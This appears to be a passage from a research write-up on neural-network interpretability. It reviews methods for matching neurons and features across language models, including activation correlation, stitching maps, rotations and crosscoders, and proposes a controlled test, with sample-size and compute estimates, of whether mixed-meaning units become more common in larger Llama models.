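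Symmetry shows only that coordinate numbers could differ between models, so Sweeney also compared activations in trained models. All the coordinates in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B matched the same-numbered coordinates in its parent, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Only 0.2% matched in Qwen2-1.5B, which was trained separately. Between Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, just 28 of 896 coordinates kept the same partner and sign across encyclopaedia articles, maths problems and code.

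Those models have the same width and come from the same company. The Llama models come from separate training runs and have different widths, so there is even less reason to expect coordinates with the same number to match. Both parts of the merged model Goliath 120B are variants of one Llama model, so inherited numbering could also explain why it works.

### Matching neurons by their activations

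The most direct way to find a neuron's counterpart in another model is to run the same text through both models and look for the neuron whose activations correlate most with its own. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) did this for five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights, using 100 million tokens to compare every neuron in one copy with every neuron in the others.

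Among so many candidates, some neuron will correlate fairly well by chance. The team therefore repeated the search after multiplying each layer's activations by a random matrix, which approximately rotates them. They used the best correlation from this second search as a baseline and subtracted it from the best correlation among the neurons themselves:

excess correlation = best match among neurons − best match after rotation

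They averaged this over the other four copies and called a neuron universal if the result was above 0.5. Between 1% and 5% of neurons passed, with about 1.3% in GPT-2 medium (1,253 of 98,304) and 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

The share of neurons counted as universal depends heavily on the cut-off. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small and found that, late in training, 11.33% of neurons were universal with a cut-off of 0.4, 5.71% with 0.5 and 2.41% with 0.6. At any of these cut-offs, most neurons have no close counterpart even in a model with the same design, size and training text.

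Gurnee and colleagues suggested that larger models might have a smaller share of universal neurons, but they had too few models to settle the question. Pythia 160M, which is close in size to GPT-2 small, had a share of only 1.26%. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* provides much better evidence, although it matches models of similar size from different families rather than small models with large ones. The number of matched neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so their share fell as models grew. Untrained networks had very few matches and no such trend.

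The matched neurons also became more selective as models grew, while the rest remained less selective. A comparison restricted to matched neurons could therefore suggest that neurons become less mixed with size even if the typical neuron becomes more mixed. Universal neurons in GPT-2 were also unusual in that they were mostly inactive but occasionally very active, as one would expect of a neuron with a single meaning. Finding out whether mixed neurons become more common requires a random sample, though matched neurons can still show whether a particular neuron changes with size.

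### Mapping one model's activations to another's

A unit's counterpart need not be a single unit. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025), the researchers fitted maps between the residual streams of smaller and larger models in the same family. If h_A and h_B are the two models' vectors for the same token, the map is

h_B ≈ h_A P + b

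where P is a matrix and b a list of offsets. A second map goes the other way. To test the maps, they ran a text through the first part of the small model, converted the vectors, and let the large model finish the prediction. The table gives the average prediction loss, where lower is better:

| Small and large model | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small model, then large |
|---|---|---|---|
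| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 |

For GPT-2, the combination predicts about as well as the small model alone. For the other two pairs, it predicts worse than either model, but still well enough to show that a simple map preserves much of the information. Chen and colleagues interpret the results as support for a weak form of universality, in which models of different sizes trained on the same data share many features.

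Researchers could use the same approach to find the 30B model's counterpart to coordinate 2000 of Llama 7B. They would fit a map from the 30B model to the 7B model that predicts coordinate 2000 as a weighted sum of all 6,656 coordinates of the larger model. Those weights define the direction to visualise in the 30B model.

Features that only the larger model represents are harder to find this way. A map from Llama 7B can reach at most 4,096 of the 6,656 dimensions in Llama 30B. Chen and colleagues found the same limit when they transferred dictionaries from small models to large ones. The transferred dictionaries were better than random ones but worse than dictionaries trained on the large model.

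McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reports that a rotation is enough to align the activations of models that differ only in their starting weights. A dictionary trained on one copy of Pythia 70M reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant would. After McCann fitted a single rotation between the two copies, the dictionary worked almost as well on the second copy as on the first. By McCann's statistical tests, the rotation was indistinguishable from a random one.

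This fits the symmetry argument, but the directions in separately trained dictionaries already matched closely before any rotation, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9. That is puzzling, because the best matches should average only about 0.2 if the rotation were random. The result comes from a very small model and needs independent confirmation.

### One dictionary for several models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads and reconstructs the activations of two models at once. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, a 2026 paper, describes the usual design. Leaving out the offsets, it is

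f = TopK(½(W_e^A x_A + W_e^B x_B))
x̂_A = W_d^A f
x̂_B = W_d^B f

where x_A and x_B are the two models' activations, and TopK keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each dictionary feature has one direction in model A and another in model B. The two models can have different widths because each has its own matrices. If a feature's two directions are about equally long, researchers treat it as shared, and if one is close to zero, they treat it as specific to the other model.

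Crosscoders tend to exaggerate how much two models share, because a feature that helps to reconstruct both reduces the loss more than a feature that helps with only one. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, also from 2026, reports a serious example from a comparison between an ordinary model and a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token. Some features that appeared to be shared had exactly opposite directions in the two models.

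The standard crosscoder is also awkward for feature visualisation because f depends on both models, while a search on one model needs a feature's activation in that model alone. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) address this during training: in half of the steps, they use only one randomly chosen model to select the active features. They trained one dictionary on four models with about a billion parameters each (versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3). When applied to one model at a time, the dictionary explained an average of 80.3% of the variance in activations, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries and 57.4% for a standard crosscoder. The four models are similar in size, so the result does not show how features change as models grow.

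There is less direct evidence on size. *Semantic Convergence*, a 2025 study of dictionary features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, found similar representations in many cases, but it covered only those two sizes and a limited number of feature groups. *One Adapter Pair per Model*, a 2026 paper, fitted one dictionary to models from several families. For each of 590 candidate features, it compared the lists of texts that most activated the feature in different models. For the median feature, about 57% of the texts on either list were on both. Many features therefore have recognisable counterparts, but a counterpart often responds to somewhat different text.

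Dictionary features shared by the small and large models would be a useful check on the search method. If the same feature gives a clean string in the small model and a jumbled one in the large model, the search has probably become less reliable. These shared features cannot show how common mixed units are, because a dictionary replaces the units with other directions.

### A fair test for the Llama family

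To find out whether mixed units become more common, researchers should draw units at random from each model. MLP neurons are the better choice, since residual coordinates are likely to be mixed at any size. The blocks should have the same relative depth, which is easy to arrange in the first Llama family:

| Relative depth | 7B | 13B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | block 8 | block 10 | block 15 |
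| 0.5 | block 16 | block 20 | block 30 |
| 0.75 | block 24 | block 30 | block 45 |

Relative depth is only an approximate guide to which blocks do similar work. Chen and colleagues found that the layer of GPT-2 medium most similar to layer 6 of 12 in GPT-2 small was layer 10 of 24, whereas relative depth would predict layer 12. Testing several depths would show whether the result depends on the choice of block.

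The test would then go as follows:

1. Run the same large collection of text through every model and record each unit's average and highest activation.
2. Search for the most activating input with one method, using the same prompt length, number of steps and number of random starting points (say five) for every unit.
3. Repeat the search for the most negative activation, since the sign of a Llama neuron is arbitrary.
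4. Group the optimised inputs for each unit and direction by theme.
5. Do all of this again on untrained models of the same sizes.

Because each model can scale its activations differently, the results need a common unit of measurement. One option is

r = (a* − ā) / (a_text − ā)

where a* is the activation of the optimised input, a_text is the activation of the best dataset example and ā is the unit's average activation. If r is below 1, the search missed an input at least as good as one that occurs in ordinary text. Multiplying all the unit's activations by the same number leaves r unchanged. For the most negative activation, a_text is the lowest activation on real text.

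Counting themes is harder. Researchers could adapt the method Kopf and colleagues use to group dataset examples, but it needs a fixed number of groups, and when Kopf and colleagues tried more groups, coherent patterns were split between them. Optimised inputs also contain leftover tokens that contribute little to the activation. Researchers should first remove any token that can be replaced without lowering the activation much, then set a rule for choosing the number of groups before comparing models.

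A theme should count only if it appears from more than one starting point and short passages about it activate the unit strongly by themselves. A unit with at least two such themes in the same direction would count as mixed. To check the procedure, researchers could include targets with known answers, such as a dictionary feature with one clear theme and the sum of two unrelated dictionary features. The people judging the themes should not know which model a string came from.

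These are the main ways in which the larger model's results could differ:

| Result in the larger model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| r is below 1 for more units | the search fails more often |
| r is about 1 or higher, and more units have several themes that each work alone | more units are polysemantic |
| r is above 1, but no theme recurs | the search finds unnatural inputs |
| mixed units become equally more common in the untrained models | the trend is an artefact of the procedure or the architecture |

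In the last row, a mixed string from an untrained model does not necessarily mean that the search failed, because a neuron with random weights may respond most strongly to unrelated tokens. The important comparison is between how much the share of mixed units rises with size in trained models and how much it rises in untrained ones.

Even a clear rise would not show that size was the cause. Llama 30B was trained on more text than 7B and 13B, so those two are the better-controlled pair. Pythia would be better for a full test, since its models come in many sizes and were trained on the same data.

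### How many units to test

The number of units required depends on the size of the difference. Suppose that 40% of units are mixed in the smaller model and 50% in the larger one. These shares are only for illustration, as the real ones are unknown. For a test with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference (its power), the number of units per model is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

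where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. With 0.4 and 0.5, this is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 384. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so about 390 units per model would be enough. A rise from 40% to 60% would need only about 100 per model, while a rise from 40% to 45% would need about 1,530.

These numbers assume that researchers classify every unit correctly. If they misclassify 10% of mixed units and 10% of clean ones, the apparent shares become 42% and 50%, and the required sample rises to about 600 units per model. A larger sample does not help if errors are more common in one model, for example because the search fails more often there.

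The searches would take a manageable amount of computing time. Thompson and colleagues' search took about 200 seconds per run on Pythia 12B. At that speed, searching from five starting points for each of 780 neurons would take about nine days on one graphics processor. Searching in both directions and adding the untrained models would bring this to about 36 days. Llama 30B would be slower, but researchers can run the searches in parallel.

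*Language Model Features* shows strings for three coordinates at block 32 of Llama 30B. All three are mixed, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval for the true share of mixed strings runs from 29% to 100%. If half of all coordinates gave mixed strings, a sample of three would be all mixed 12.5% of the time. These calculations treat the coordinates as independent random draws, but Badger chose three consecutive ones, and their strings share most of their tokens. There are also no comparable strings from the smaller models, so the share can't be compared across model sizes.
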